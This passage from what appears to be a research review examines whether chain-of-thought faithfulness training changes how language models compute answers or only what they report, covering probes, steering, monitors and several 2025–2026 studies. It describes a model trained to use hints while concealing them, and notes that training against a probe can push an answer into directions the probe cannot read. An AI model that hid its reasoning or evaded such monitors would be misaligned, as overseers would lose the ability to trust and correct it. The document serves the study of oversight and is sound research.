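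Any test of resistance to bad suggestions should also include helpful ones, because a model can pass by ignoring all suggestions. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) states this problem in its title. Chua and colleagues saw a possible sign of it when accuracy on tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes exactly fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after training.

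### Training a model to admit a cue

A model can also learn to keep following a cue and say so. Hase and Potts describe verbalization fine-tuning, in which a language model takes reasoning that concealed a cue's influence and rewrites it to mention the cue. The original model then trains on the rewritten text. This directly rewards mentioning the cue, but not reaching the answer differently. The simplest prediction is that the model will acknowledge the cue more often but follow it just as often, and that its early answer and that answer's response to steering will stay the same.

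The mechanism could still change as a side effect. Once a model has written "I am following the professor's suggestion", that sentence becomes part of the input for later tokens, and the answer may come to depend on it. A researcher could test this by deleting the sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

### Training a model to write predictive reasoning

Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training (CST) rewards reasoning that helps another model predict what the trained model would do in a different situation. In the main version, the model answers a two-option question with a cue and the same question without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model being trained rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right. The training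 loss for each question is

loss = −*R* log P(rewritten response) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − P(original response) + *ε*)

This makes the rewritten response more likely and the original one less likely. The weight *R* depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with giving it only the answer. The constant *ε* keeps the calculation stable.

To measure the result, they asked how well a monitor could detect answers that the cue had changed:

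G-mean = √(share of changed answers detected × share of unchanged answers correctly cleared)

A model that attributed every answer to the cue would have a G-mean of 0, because the monitor would flag every unchanged answer as changed. For GPT-OSS 120B, CST raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor detected 87% of changed answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In a separate comparison, CST raised the G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5.

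A monitor that saw only the answers did about as well before and after CST on the cued questions. Hase and Potts conclude that the improvement came from the reasoning and not from different answers. Their training data also encouraged stability, because it included many of the model's own responses to questions without cues. So CST, too, should mainly change what the model reports. But a model can reach the same answer in a different way, which their main experiments might not detect because they measure behaviour, not activations.

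In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last donut was morally unacceptable and says she thinks it wasn't. Before CST, GPT-OSS noted her opinion, argued that the offence was minor and answered "no". After CST, it argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to match her perspective, and again answered "no". The admission may now produce the answer, or it may be a more candid report of an answer the model had before it began reasoning. Probing the model before it reasons, steering it at that point, and deleting the admission would help distinguish these possibilities.

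CST also worked poorly on cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For these, Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, while for cues in favour of an option it rose from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts suspect this is because language models have difficulty with negation. Whatever the cause, the model seems to have learned to report only certain kinds of influence on its answers.

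### Carrying the old probe over and fitting a new one

There are two ways to probe for an early answer after training. A carried-over probe is the original model's probe, applied unchanged to the trained model. A refitted probe comes from repeating the procedure on the trained model's activations, with the same questions and the same rule for choosing a layer.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and "yes" and "no" questions differ only in the first before faithfulness training. After training, they differ only in the second, by the same amount. The old probe uses only the first number, so its AUC drops to 0.5, while a probe fitted to the new activations does as well as the old one used to. A researcher who tested only the old probe would wrongly conclude that training had removed the early answer, and one who tested only the new probe would not notice that the answer's representation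 had moved.

Most moves are less complete. If the separating direction turns by an angle *θ*, the old probe still picks up a share cos *θ* of the separation. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, then

AUC = Φ(*d* cos *θ* / √2)

where *d* is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to *d* = 2.09. A turn of 35° leaves 82% of this separation, and the AUC falls only to 0.89.

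The loss can be smaller still in real models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes for harmful requests from four base models on chat and reasoning models made from them. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the base model's probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angle alone would predict. Directions for 38 labels unrelated to safety had turned by similar amounts in those models. A researcher who finds that the early-answer direction has turned should therefore check whether directions for unrelated labels, such as the question's topic, have turned as much.

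Probes for harmful requests may not behave like probes for early answers. Carried-over and refitted probes can also give different trends. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found this in post-training when they probed for which task the prompt had assigned to a given name. Before carrying a probe over, it is worth checking that it works on new data from the original model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does this with probes for whether a model treats a statement as true, and reports held-out AUCs of 0.947 and 0.966 for two models.

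The old probe can appear to fail for simpler reasons. If training adds the same vector to every activation, all the probe's scores shift equally. The AUC stays the same, but accuracy with the old cut-off can fall to chance. A different chat template can also change the activations, so each checkpoint should receive the same tokens. Training may also change some of the model's answers, and with them the labels used to score the probe. Repeating the test on questions that all three checkpoints answer the same way removes this problem.

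If a probe refitted to the trained model succeeds, it may be detecting a different feature from the one the old probe detected. Applying the new probe to the original model can show whether that feature was already there. If both probes fail on the trained model, the researcher should try other layers, earlier tokens and a non-linear probe, and ask the model to answer without reasoning first, before concluding that it no longer settles its answer early.

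### When a probe was part of the training

Some methods, including ProFIL and Hong and colleagues' method, use a probe in training. A better score from that probe afterwards is weak evidence that the model has become more faithful, because training favours any change that improves the score, whether or not it makes the reasoning more faithful. A linear probe detects only changes along its own direction. If training penalised the model when a probe could detect an early answer, the model could remove the answer from that direction and keep it in another. Similarly, after activation consistency training, a smaller distance between activations shows that the training met its target, but a separate test is needed to show whether the cue has lost its influence.

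A new probe fitted to the trained model would detect an answer that had only moved to another direction in its activations. The new probe should use new questions and labels that don't come from the old probe. For example, if the probe estimates whether a model adds the partial products it has written, the researcher could change one of those products in the trained model's text and label each case by whether the sum changes. ProFIL's audit used forced answers to relabel responses, but its probe still read a frozen copy of the original model.

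The lens is another option, since it needs no probe. Steering the model or altering its reasoning is better still, because these tests measure whether the final answer changes rather than what a classifier detects. But a steering vector taken from the probe used in training may miss the same things the probe misses, so the researcher should fit a new vector.

### A worked comparison with invented numbers

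Suppose a test uses 400 two-option questions that the original model can answer without reasoning. Each model answers "yes" to 200 and "no" to the other 200. The results in this table are invented, and each is an average over several training runs.

| Measure | Original | Control | Faithfulness-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe before the CoT, AUC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Carried-over probe before the CoT, AUC | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
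| Answers flipped by steering before the CoT | 48% | 46% | 15% |
| Answers flipped by altered reasoning | 20% | 22% | 60% |

To judge the change from 0.93 to 0.92, we need the standard error of an AUC. With *n* questions in each class and an AUC of *A*, a standard approximation is

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n* − 1)(*A*/(2 − *A*) − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(2*A*²/(1 + *A*) − *A*²)] / *n*²

For *A* = 0.93 and *n* = 200, this gives

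SE² = (0.065 + 0.848 + 6.242) / 40,000 = 0.000179

so the standard error is about 0.013. For 0.92 it is about 0.014. If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of √(0.013² + 0.014²), or about 0.02. Testing both models on the same questions should make it smaller, but even if it were half as large, a change of 0.01 would be only one standard error. There is no detectable change in how well a new probe reads the early answer. A small change remains possible, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of about 0.03.

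The carried-over probe fell to 0.71, a drop much too large to be noise. Under the same assumptions as before, the direction has turned by about 67°. The control's probe barely changed, so ordinary further training doesn't explain the turn. The early answer is still present, but the model encodes it differently.

The 15% is meaningful only if the steering vector comes from the trained model's own activations, with its strength matched to the distance between that model's average "yes" and "no" activations. The original model's vector would now point largely in the wrong direction, so it would flip fewer answers even if the trained model relied on its early answer as much as before.

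Training can also change how susceptible a model is to steering in general. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter model towards the correct answer on questions they had got wrong. At the same strength relative to the activation's length, steering corrected 9 of 324 errors early in pre-training and 241 of 271 at the end. Random vectors corrected 5 of the early errors and 21 of the late ones. The researcher in the invented example should therefore test random vectors on all three models, and check that the trained model still responds when the vector is added during the answer itself.

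If those controls show nothing unusual, the fall from 48% to 15% means the early answer has less influence on the final one. With 400 questions, the standard error of this 33-point difference is about 3 points. The rise from 20% to 60% means the written reasoning has more influence, provided the model hasn't just become easier to mislead. Altering a sentence irrelevant to the answer would test this, because it should flip few answers. Together, the results support the view that training changed the mechanism, so that the early answer is still present but the model uses it less.

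Suppose a second invented model acknowledges hints in 85% of the responses they influence, up from 25% before training. It follows hints as often as before. The refitted and carried-over probes still have AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92, steering flips 47% of answers, and altered reasoning flips 21%. This is a reporting change. It would help someone reading the reasoning spot the influence of hints, but there is no sign that the model reaches its answers differently. The researcher should also count acknowledgements in responses where the hint made no difference. If those rose too, the model may only have learned to mention hints.

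The mathematics results in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* resemble a pure reporting change. Compared with ordinary training, the CoT gradient made hints more visible in the reasoning but no less influential. However, the question's share of the gradient also fell, so reporting wasn't the only thing that changed.

### Checkpoints along the way

Comparing only the start and end of training can miss a change that later reverses. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to write intermediate steps before answering questions about a made-up set of facts. Throughout training, they measured how often the models reached a correct answer after writing wrong steps. On tasks that involved comparing or sorting values, this was rare at first, became common, and then became rare again. A researcher who stopped training too early might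 mistake the middle phase for the lasting result.

The checkpoints need to fall in the right places. Pengmei and colleagues found that accuracy approximately follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the number of training steps *t*:

accuracy = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(log₁₀ *t* − log₁₀ *t*₀)))

For one version of the comparison task, the fitted values are *L* = 0.94, *k* = 5.8 and *t*₀ = 16,000. Accuracy is then 14% after 8,000 steps, 47% after 16,000 and 80% after 32,000. Saving a checkpoint each time the number of steps doubles would capture this rise, while saving one every 50,000 steps would miss most of it.

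Pengmei and colleagues also trained probes to predict the final answer at each layer throughout training. In models that answered directly, the answer became easier to predict with each layer, while in models that wrote steps, it was easy to predict at every layer. It is unclear whether the step-writing models had settled the answer before reasoning, because the researchers place the probe at the end of the question in the appendix but attribute the result in the main text to the written steps already being in the context. Probe accuracy over training is useful for studying early answers only if the probe's position is known and comes before the reasoning.

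Checkpoints from partway through training can also help identify the cause of a change. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) studied models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. They gave GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, puzzles with two possible answers, then edited each puzzle so that the other answer became correct. One training method, COCONUT, gradually replaces written steps with internal vectors. Over ten passes through the training data with this method, the model's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Among the puzzles it got right, the share it switched to the new answer after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

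Another method, CODI, produced a model that hardly ever switched, even early in training. At the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, the two models switched in 16.6% and 3.8% of cases, so both looked unresponsive. Only the earlier checkpoints showed that the COCONUT model had responded well before losing this ability.

The drop occurred when training replaced a third written step with an internal vector. To test whether the replacement caused it, Jin and colleagues went back to the checkpoint just before it and trained for six more epochs before replacing the step. The model stayed responsive during those epochs and became less responsive after the replacement. In separate runs, they trained each internal vector to predict the first token of the concept that the replaced step had led to, which raised the final rate of switching from 10% to 30%. Researchers studying faithfulness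 training could use saved checkpoints in the same way, for example by switching off the faithfulness term partway through training and checking whether the effect stops growing.

Their results also give reason to interpret interventions cautiously. During training, replacing the internal vectors with noise came to affect the model's preferred answer less, even on puzzles where the model still responded correctly to the edit. On school mathematics problems, the output became less sensitive to noise during training when the model chose between two options, but more sensitive when it had to write the number itself. A comparison based only on two-option questions may therefore not hold for open-ended ones.

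### What each pattern of results supports

Each row in this table applies only if the pattern appears across several runs and the control does not show the same change. If the control does show it, further training alone is enough to explain the change.

| Result after faithfulness training | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Refitted probe works, carried-over probe fails | The early answer is still readable but encoded differently. This doesn't show whether the model uses it. |
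| Refitted probe works, steering before the CoT flips fewer answers, altered reasoning flips more | The early answer is present but less used, and the text matters more. This supports a mechanism change. |
| Steering before the CoT flips fewer answers, altered reasoning flips no more than before | The model is harder to steer, or the answer is stored elsewhere. There is no evidence that it relies more on the text. |
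| Altered reasoning flips more answers, steering before the CoT flips as many as before | The text has more influence, but the early answer still matters. The model may also be easier to mislead. |
| Both probes fail, and the model can no longer answer correctly without reasoning | The early answer has probably gone, if other layers, positions and kinds of probe also find nothing. |
| Both probes fail, but the model can still answer correctly without reasoning | The probes are missing the answer, or the model computes it only when asked for it directly. |
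| The model acknowledges hints more often, and nothing else changes | This supports a reporting change. |
| The model follows hints less often, with no change on questions without hints | The model resists hints better. Its early answers to ordinary questions are unaffected. |
| Only the score of a probe used in training improves | The training met its target. There is no independent evidence of greater faithfulness. |

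## What faithfulness training has been found to change

Hong and colleagues have run the most direct test of whether faithfulness training changes how a model computes its answer or only what it writes. They measured how often three models' written reasoning matched their internal computation, trained the models to make the two match more often, and then checked which had changed. They conclude that in multiplication the models began to use the partial products they had written, but on two-hop questions and questions with misleading hints they mostly changed what they reported. The measurements don't rule out some other explanations.

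### Labelling what a model uses and what it states

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, with Qwen's long thinking mode switched off. For each task, Hong and colleagues picked one strategy and gave every response two yes-or-no labels, one for whether the model used the strategy internally and one for whether its CoT stated it.

A two-hop question might ask who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is. The strategy is to identify the "bridge", Justin Bieber, first. The CoT states the strategy if his name appears where the first written step ends and the second begins. To detect whether the model used the strategy internally, the researchers trained a linear probe on one-hop questions to predict the answer's first token from the activation at the end of the subject's name. They applied the probe at "Hailey Bieber" in both the question and the first written step, and counted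 a detection at either place. The question comes before the reasoning, but the researchers used the probe there to detect the bridge, not the final answer.

In the hint task, a user suggests a wrong option on a multiple-choice question. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the CoT acknowledges the suggestion. A probe estimates whether the suggestion influenced the model. It was trained on cases where adding the suggestion raised the probability of the suggested option by more than 0.1. The paper's main text places this probe at the end of the hint, before the reasoning, but its appendix places it at the answer letter, after the reasoning. The appendix is probably right, because the scores leave out responses that contain no answer letter.

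In the multiplication task, every prompt includes an instruction to write out the full long multiplication. The CoT counts as stating the strategy if the written partial products add up to the written sum. The model counts as using the strategy if its sum changes to match an altered partial product exactly, as in the earlier example of changing 558 to 561. The researchers altered one product at a time, by up to 9 in either direction, and trained their probe on the outcomes.

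The multiplication results from before training seem to come from the alteration test, not the probe. The appendix describes them as a causal metric that requires no probe, and reports that Qwen's answer followed an altered product in 66.3% of problems, the same share that the main results count as internal use.

### Working out one score

Hong and colleagues call their score CoT-Interpretability Alignment (CIA). For Qwen3-8B on multiplication, the labels before training were as follows.

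| | CoT states the strategy | CoT does not state it |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses it | 58.4% | 7.9% |
| Model does not use it | 23.6% | 10.2% |

The F1 score for a label is twice the share of cases where both labels have that value, divided by the same quantity plus all the disagreements:

F1 for "yes" = 2 × 58.4 / (2 × 58.4 + 7.9 + 23.6) = 0.79

F1 for "no" = 2 × 10.2 / (2 × 10.2 + 7.9 + 23.6) = 0.39

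CIA is the average of the two F1 scores, or macro-F1, and is 0.59 here. Averaging gives the rarer "no" cases as much weight as the "yes" cases, so a model can't score well just by stating the strategy every time. If the two labels were as common as they are here but unrelated, the score would be about 0.48, so Qwen's 0.59 shows only a modest connection between them.

Before training, CIA ranged from 0.448 to 0.759 across the nine combinations of model and task. More accurate models didn't consistently have higher CIA. Gemma was the most accurate on two-hop questions and had the lowest CIA. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got more multiplications right than the 8-billion version (80.5% against 76.3%), but its answer followed an altered product in only 45.6% of problems. Hong and colleagues draw no general conclusion about size from this one comparison on one task.

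### Gains from three kinds of training

Each method starts from 16 sampled responses per question. Rejection sampling keeps the responses whose two labels agree, whether or not the answer is correct, and fine-tunes the model on them. The other two methods use a reward:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 1 if the two labels agree

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs the three highest-reward responses with the three lowest-reward ones and trains the model to prefer the better response in each pair. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each response's reward with its group's average and trains the model to make above-average responses more likely.

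| Task and model | CIA before | Rejection sampling | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop, Llama | 0.467 | 0.587 | 0.523 | 0.516 |
| Two-hop, Qwen | 0.511 | 0.712 | 0.549 | 0.539 |
| Two-hop, Gemma | 0.448 | 0.689 | 0.551 | 0.574 |
| Hints, Llama | 0.595 | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.615 |
| Hints, Qwen | 0.586 | 0.639 | 0.707 | 0.624 |
| Hints, Gemma | 0.574 | 0.652 | 0.729 | 0.638 |
| Multiplication, Llama | 0.587 | 0.692 | 0.650 | 0.521 |
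| Multiplication, Qwen | 0.590 | 0.655 | 0.678 | 0.625 |
| Multiplication, Gemma | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.870 | 0.778 |

Hong and colleagues found that 25 of the 27 results after training were statistically significant improvements. Only Llama's multiplication score after GRPO clearly fell, from 0.587 to 0.521, even though the model's accuracy on that task rose from 34.7% to 45.6%. Multiplication accuracy rose under every method, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the other tasks never fell by more than 1.5 points.

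The gains in CIA depend on the agreement reward, not just on further training. When the researchers ran DPO with only the accuracy reward, CIA stayed near its original level or fell below it. With only the agreement reward, CIA rose nearly as much as with both rewards, but accuracy fell on two-hop questions and hints, though it rose on multiplication. However, the researchers describe only one training seed. Their error margins come from sampling the trained models' responses three times, so they don't include differences between training runs.

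### Second tools and transfer between tasks

Because the training used a probe's labels, Hong and colleagues rescored everything with a second method for each task, and all 27 of these scores rose after training. For the two-hop bridge, they used a tuned lens. For hints, they checked whether adding the hint switched the answer to the suggested option. For multiplication, they measured whether attention concentrated on the partial products while the model wrote the sum.

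This support is weaker for some tasks than for others. The researchers say they trained the probe on the hint check, and they acknowledge that the two therefore aren't independent. The hint check still has the advantage of measuring the trained model's answers directly. In multiplication, the attention measure matched the alteration test on only 65.3% of Qwen's problems, slightly below the 66.3% that would have matched if every problem had been labelled "used". After GRPO, Llama's attention-based score rose from 0.618 to 0.665 while its main score fell.

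Hong and colleagues also trained Qwen and Gemma on one task and tested them on the others. Training on two-hop questions raised CIA on hints by 0.09 to 0.17, and training on hints raised it on two-hop questions by 0.09 to 0.10. But training on multiplication raised the other scores by at most 0.03, and training on the other tasks changed the multiplication score by −0.02 to +0.04. The researchers suggest that two-hop questions and hints both draw on a skill of honest reporting, while multiplication requires following written steps.

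### Changed computation or changed reports

A comparison of each response's labels before and after DPO in Qwen3-8B showed which label had moved. In multiplication, the largest shift was from stating the strategy without using it to both stating and using it, in 7.6% of problems. On hints, it was from acknowledging a hint that hadn't driven the answer to not acknowledging it, in 8.2%. On two-hop questions, it was from stating without using to doing neither, in 21.0%.

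The two-hop figure is hard to reconcile with the training results. If 21% of responses had shifted this way and nothing else had changed, Qwen's CIA would have risen to about 0.68, but DPO raised it only to 0.549, compared with 0.712 for rejection sampling. Either other shifts cancelled most of the gain from DPO, or the figure comes from a different training run.

The researchers then intervened on the strategy itself and counted how often the output changed. These rates are averages over the three models and cover only cases whose labels had shifted towards agreement.

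| Task | Intervention | Output changed, before training | Output changed, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Replace the written partial products with wrong values | 29.0% | 72.0% |
| Two-hop | Replace the bridge's activation with one from another question | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Hints | Remove the hint | 59.5% | 62.7% |

Hong and colleagues think the rate rose sharply on multiplication because of a mechanism change, in which the models came to depend on the partial products they had written. The stable rates on the other tasks suggest a reporting change, in which the models wrote different text but computed their answers in much the same way.

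The 72% applies only to the cases selected for having shifted. Hong and colleagues plot the rates for the whole test sets in a bar chart but don't print the numbers, saying only that the pattern was the same and the changes were smaller. The other results allow a rough estimate of Qwen's overall rate after training. Before training, 66.3% of its sums followed an altered product. If the sums in another 7.6% of problems began to do so and none stopped, the rate would reach about 74%.

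### How secure the distinction is

Part of the rise in multiplication could come just from selecting cases that shifted. Suppose a model follows an altered product half the time at random, and training does nothing. If we pick the problems where it didn't follow the alteration before training but did afterwards, those same results will show a rise from 0% to 100%. A fresh round of alterations would remove this effect, because an unchanged model would then score about the same on any set of problems before and after training. Hong and colleagues don't say whether they ran one.

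The multiplication intervention also closely resembles the test that produced the labels, since both alter the written products and look at the sum. This makes it a good check that the probe's result wasn't misleading, but not a second kind of evidence. A more independent test would change the numbers in the original question and leave the written products alone. A model that adds its written products should then give the same sum.

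Selection also affects the contrast between tasks. In multiplication, the main shift was in the label for internal use, while on hints and two-hop questions it was in the label for what the CoT states. Because the cases were sorted by these labels, we would expect the intervention to show a larger change in multiplication. The whole-test rates aren't affected by this selection, so their exact values matter.

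The rates of about 60% on the other two tasks are puzzling too. In most of the hint cases that shifted, at least for Qwen, the hint supposedly had no influence before or after training, so removing it should have changed few outputs. The probe may be missing some of the hint's influence, or many outputs may change for unrelated reasons, such as random sampling. Repeating the run with nothing removed would show how often outputs change anyway.

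Even if training were firmly shown to change how a model multiplies, that wouldn't show that an early answer had disappeared, because the probe reads an activation just before the sum. The model could have the same rough estimate of 62 × 79 at the end of the prompt before and after training, but the estimate might no longer affect the sum. The model could also have had no early answer before training, which Kudo and colleagues' results on sums with several steps make plausible for models of this size.

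A probe this close to the sum may also detect the text that is about to appear. Han and colleagues showed this with Qwen3.5-4B on their synthetic puzzle. They probed the token just before the model first named a wrong option, before it had named the right one. One probe predicted the option about to be named with 96.6% accuracy. Another probe of the same design, trained to predict the final answer, was 22.1% accurate, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The pattern reversed in Qwen3-8B's long reasoning on MMLU, where the final answer was easier to predict than the next option the model mentioned.

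The multiplication probe predicts whether the sum would follow an altered product, not the digits of the sum. But it could succeed partly by detecting how confident the model is in the number it is about to write. Hong and colleagues checked for something similar by comparing probe scores for wrong answers that followed the written products and correct answers that didn't. A probe that only detected correctness would score the correct answers higher, but the wrong ones scored higher, at 0.585 against 0.340 for Qwen and 0.595 against 0.496 for Gemma. The Qwen result is fairly convincing. Gemma's gap is small, and they give no figures for Llama.

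They also don't describe refitting any probe to a model after faithfulness training. They say they kept the same heads and threshold for the attention measure in multiplication. A probe that isn't refitted can become less accurate even when the model's weights stay the same. Switching on Qwen's thinking mode lowered the hint probe's macro-F1 from 0.920 to 0.775, and refitting the probe to text from that mode raised it to 0.894. Parekh and Goyal did check ProFIL's frozen probe against new labels from trained models' responses. The two-hop results lack a similar check, so some of the gains could come from a change in how the model encodes the bridge.

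### Fewer claims instead of more admissions

The most common improvement on hints was that the model stopped acknowledging a hint it hadn't relied on. That can make the model's account of its reasoning more accurate, but the judge's definition of acknowledgement is very broad. In one example, five lemons cost $2.00 and the user suggests that each costs $0.10. Qwen works out $0.40 and explains that the user's suggestion is incorrect. The judge counts this as acknowledging the hint, so if the probe detects no influence from the hint, the response counts as misaligned even though everything Qwen wrote is true.

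Training on this score would then encourage Qwen to leave out the correction, which would raise CIA but make the model's reasoning less informative to an overseer. The overseer would benefit more if the model began to acknowledge hints that had driven its answer. In the original Qwen model, 10.1% of responses used a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 27% to 30% in Llama and Gemma. A useful report of the training would give the change in these unacknowledged cases separately.

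A model can have a low CIA score while rarely concealing the hints it uses, as results from Qwen's thinking mode show. When a hint drove the answer, the full output acknowledged it in more than 90% of cases, though the final answer after the thinking did so in only 24% to 41%. CIA on the full output was still only 0.352, because in 60% of responses the model discussed a hint that, according to the probe, it hadn't used. Rejection sampling and DPO raised this score by 0.050 and 0.043, respectively. In a second reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three of the four scores rose and one fell, and only one of the rises was statistically significant.

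The two-hop shift could also have come from models naming a different person as the bridge while still claiming to reason in two steps. The prompt requires every response to name a bridge, and a response counts as aligned even if it names the wrong one, as long as the probe detects that same wrong bridge internally. Hong and colleagues instead say the models stopped claiming a process they hadn't carried out.

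One of the printed examples shows how hard it is to tell whether only the model's reporting has changed. Before training, Llama answers a question about forward rolls correctly and doesn't mention the user's wrong suggestion. After GRPO, it mentions the suggestion, repeats the argument for the correct option and then chooses the suggested one. The paper labels this as a change in how the model reports, but the answer changed too.

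Other faithfulness scores can also rise for unwelcome reasons. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on several faithfulness metrics. The researchers then read the 20 chains of thought whose scores had risen most on each metric. Some had become shorter or more consistent with the answer, but others had become post-hoc rationalisations, which such training is meant to reduce. Because the researchers read only the chains with the largest gains, these examples don't show how common each pattern is.

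*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports a finding similar to Hong and colleagues'. Models trained with masked attention kept using lookup tables to pass coding tests but included them in their reasoning more often.

### Training a model to hide its use of hints

Singhal and Kumar studied the opposite case, a Gemma 3 1B model trained to exploit hints without mentioning them. The model scored 98% with hints and 38% without, so it almost certainly takes its answers from them. They asked whether an auditor could detect this from the model's activations.

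Singhal and Kumar used feature networks called cross-layer transcoders, which had learned only from the original Gemma model, as anomaly detectors. Where the transcoders failed to reproduce the trained model's activations, Singhal and Kumar inferred that the training had added something new. These failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features, one in layer 12 and one in layer 15, were active on every prompt tested in the trained model and never active in the original, so they may be part of the hiding mechanism.

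The pattern of failures was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar say this proves that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. But they also found that the signal specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total change from training, and that the transcoders couldn't distinguish it from harmless changes in format. If most of the change is unrelated to hints, we would expect a high correlation even if their conclusion were wrong.

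The features may also misrepresent how the computation works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose workings are known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. An auditor using this method could therefore see that training had changed the Gemma model but might not be able to tell that the change was concealment. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the model settles on the hinted answer before its reasoning or during it.

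Models can come to depend less on their reasoning without any training to deceive. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) tested models at successive stages of ordinary training with a CoT, replacing each model's reasoning with a randomly chosen trace that supported a different action. In ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, later checkpoints kept the original action more often, and the same broad trend appeared in two other environments. Part of this may be an improvement, since a better model should reject reasoning that doesn't fit its situation. But a faithfulness method that only kept the reasoning's influence constant would still do better than ordinary training.

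### Stated reasons and internal reasons

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied models that repeatedly decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Qwen3-8B reads part of a conversation, reasons about it, and then outputs one of two symbols. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time, for example when someone has stated a wrong fact or needs a concept defined.

The model was trained with GRPO under two different rewards. One counted only whether the decision was correct. The other added a 30% bonus to a correct decision if the model decided differently when its reasoning was cut off partway. This bonus was meant to make the decision depend on the reasoning.

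The conversations involve five kinds of gap that an assistant could fill, so Mendi and Bent could compare the reason a model stated with the true one. GPT-5 classified the stated reasons, which matched the true reason in 37.8% of cases for the original model, 42.5% after training for accuracy and 47.4% with the faithfulness bonus. Training made the explanations correct more often, but a model can state the correct reason without having based its decision on it.

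To look for the internal reason, the researchers trained probes on cases where the stated and true reasons agreed. They then applied the probes to the 82 to 89 cases per model where the two reasons differed.

| Model and position | Probe matches the true reason | Probe matches the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before the CoT | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| Original, end of the CoT | 20.2% | 40.4% |
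| Accuracy reward, before the CoT | 20.2% | 51.2% |
| Accuracy reward, end of the CoT | 14.3% | 51.2% |
| Faithfulness bonus, before the CoT | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| Faithfulness bonus, end of the CoT | 19.5% | 39.0% |

In the original model and the one with the faithfulness bonus, the probe matched the stated reason better only at the end. By then the activations also reflect the explanation the model has just written, so the match doesn't show that the reason existed beforehand. Mendi and Bent conclude that the models construct their explanations during the reasoning.

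The paper reports that the match with the stated reason largely disappears before the chain of thought in all three models, but the model with the accuracy reward matched the stated reason in 51.2% of cases at both positions. For that model, the difference from the true reason was not statistically significant, so it may be noise, but the conclusion is still less general than the paper suggests. The categories are also unreliable. Two people who classified the same 120 explanations agreed on only 38.3% of them.

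### One decision probed before and after training

Mendi and Bent also appear to have run the only published test that probes a model's decision before it writes its reasoning, and does so both before and after training with a faithfulness reward. They fitted separate linear probes to the original model and to one model from each kind of training, using every second layer.

In the original model, the probe before the CoT predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.664. A simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so there was little sign of an early decision. The AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at one-quarter, one-half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end, just before the model states its decision. Some of the rise may reflect the symbol the model is about to write.

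Training changed none of this. Before the CoT, probe accuracy for all three models was within or near the range of probes trained on shuffled labels at every layer tested. At the end of the CoT, the probes for all three models became highly accurate by about layers 16 to 20.

The method can detect a decision at the end of the prompt when there is one. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned another version of the model to output its decision immediately, without reasoning, and a probe predicted that decision with an AUC of 0.997. But that decision is the next token, so it is easier to detect than an answer the model states after a long CoT.

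The unchanged result is weak evidence about the effects of successful faithfulness training, because the faithfulness reward didn't work. To measure how much a decision depended on the content of the reasoning, Mendi and Bent compared two ways of altering the reasoning. In the original model, cutting it in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The 12.6-point gap shows that the first half of the real reasoning helped preserve the decision.

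They trained three models with each reward and measured the same gap:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| With faithfulness bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

Both averages are below the original model's 12.6. The faithfulness bonus did better than the accuracy reward by 5.6 points on average, but with three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 5.5 points. Each of the six results was statistically significant when judged on its test questions alone. With only one run per reward, the difference could have been 15 points in favour of the bonus or 3 points against it, depending on the runs. This is a good reason for caution about Hong and colleagues' results, which appear to rest on one training run per method.

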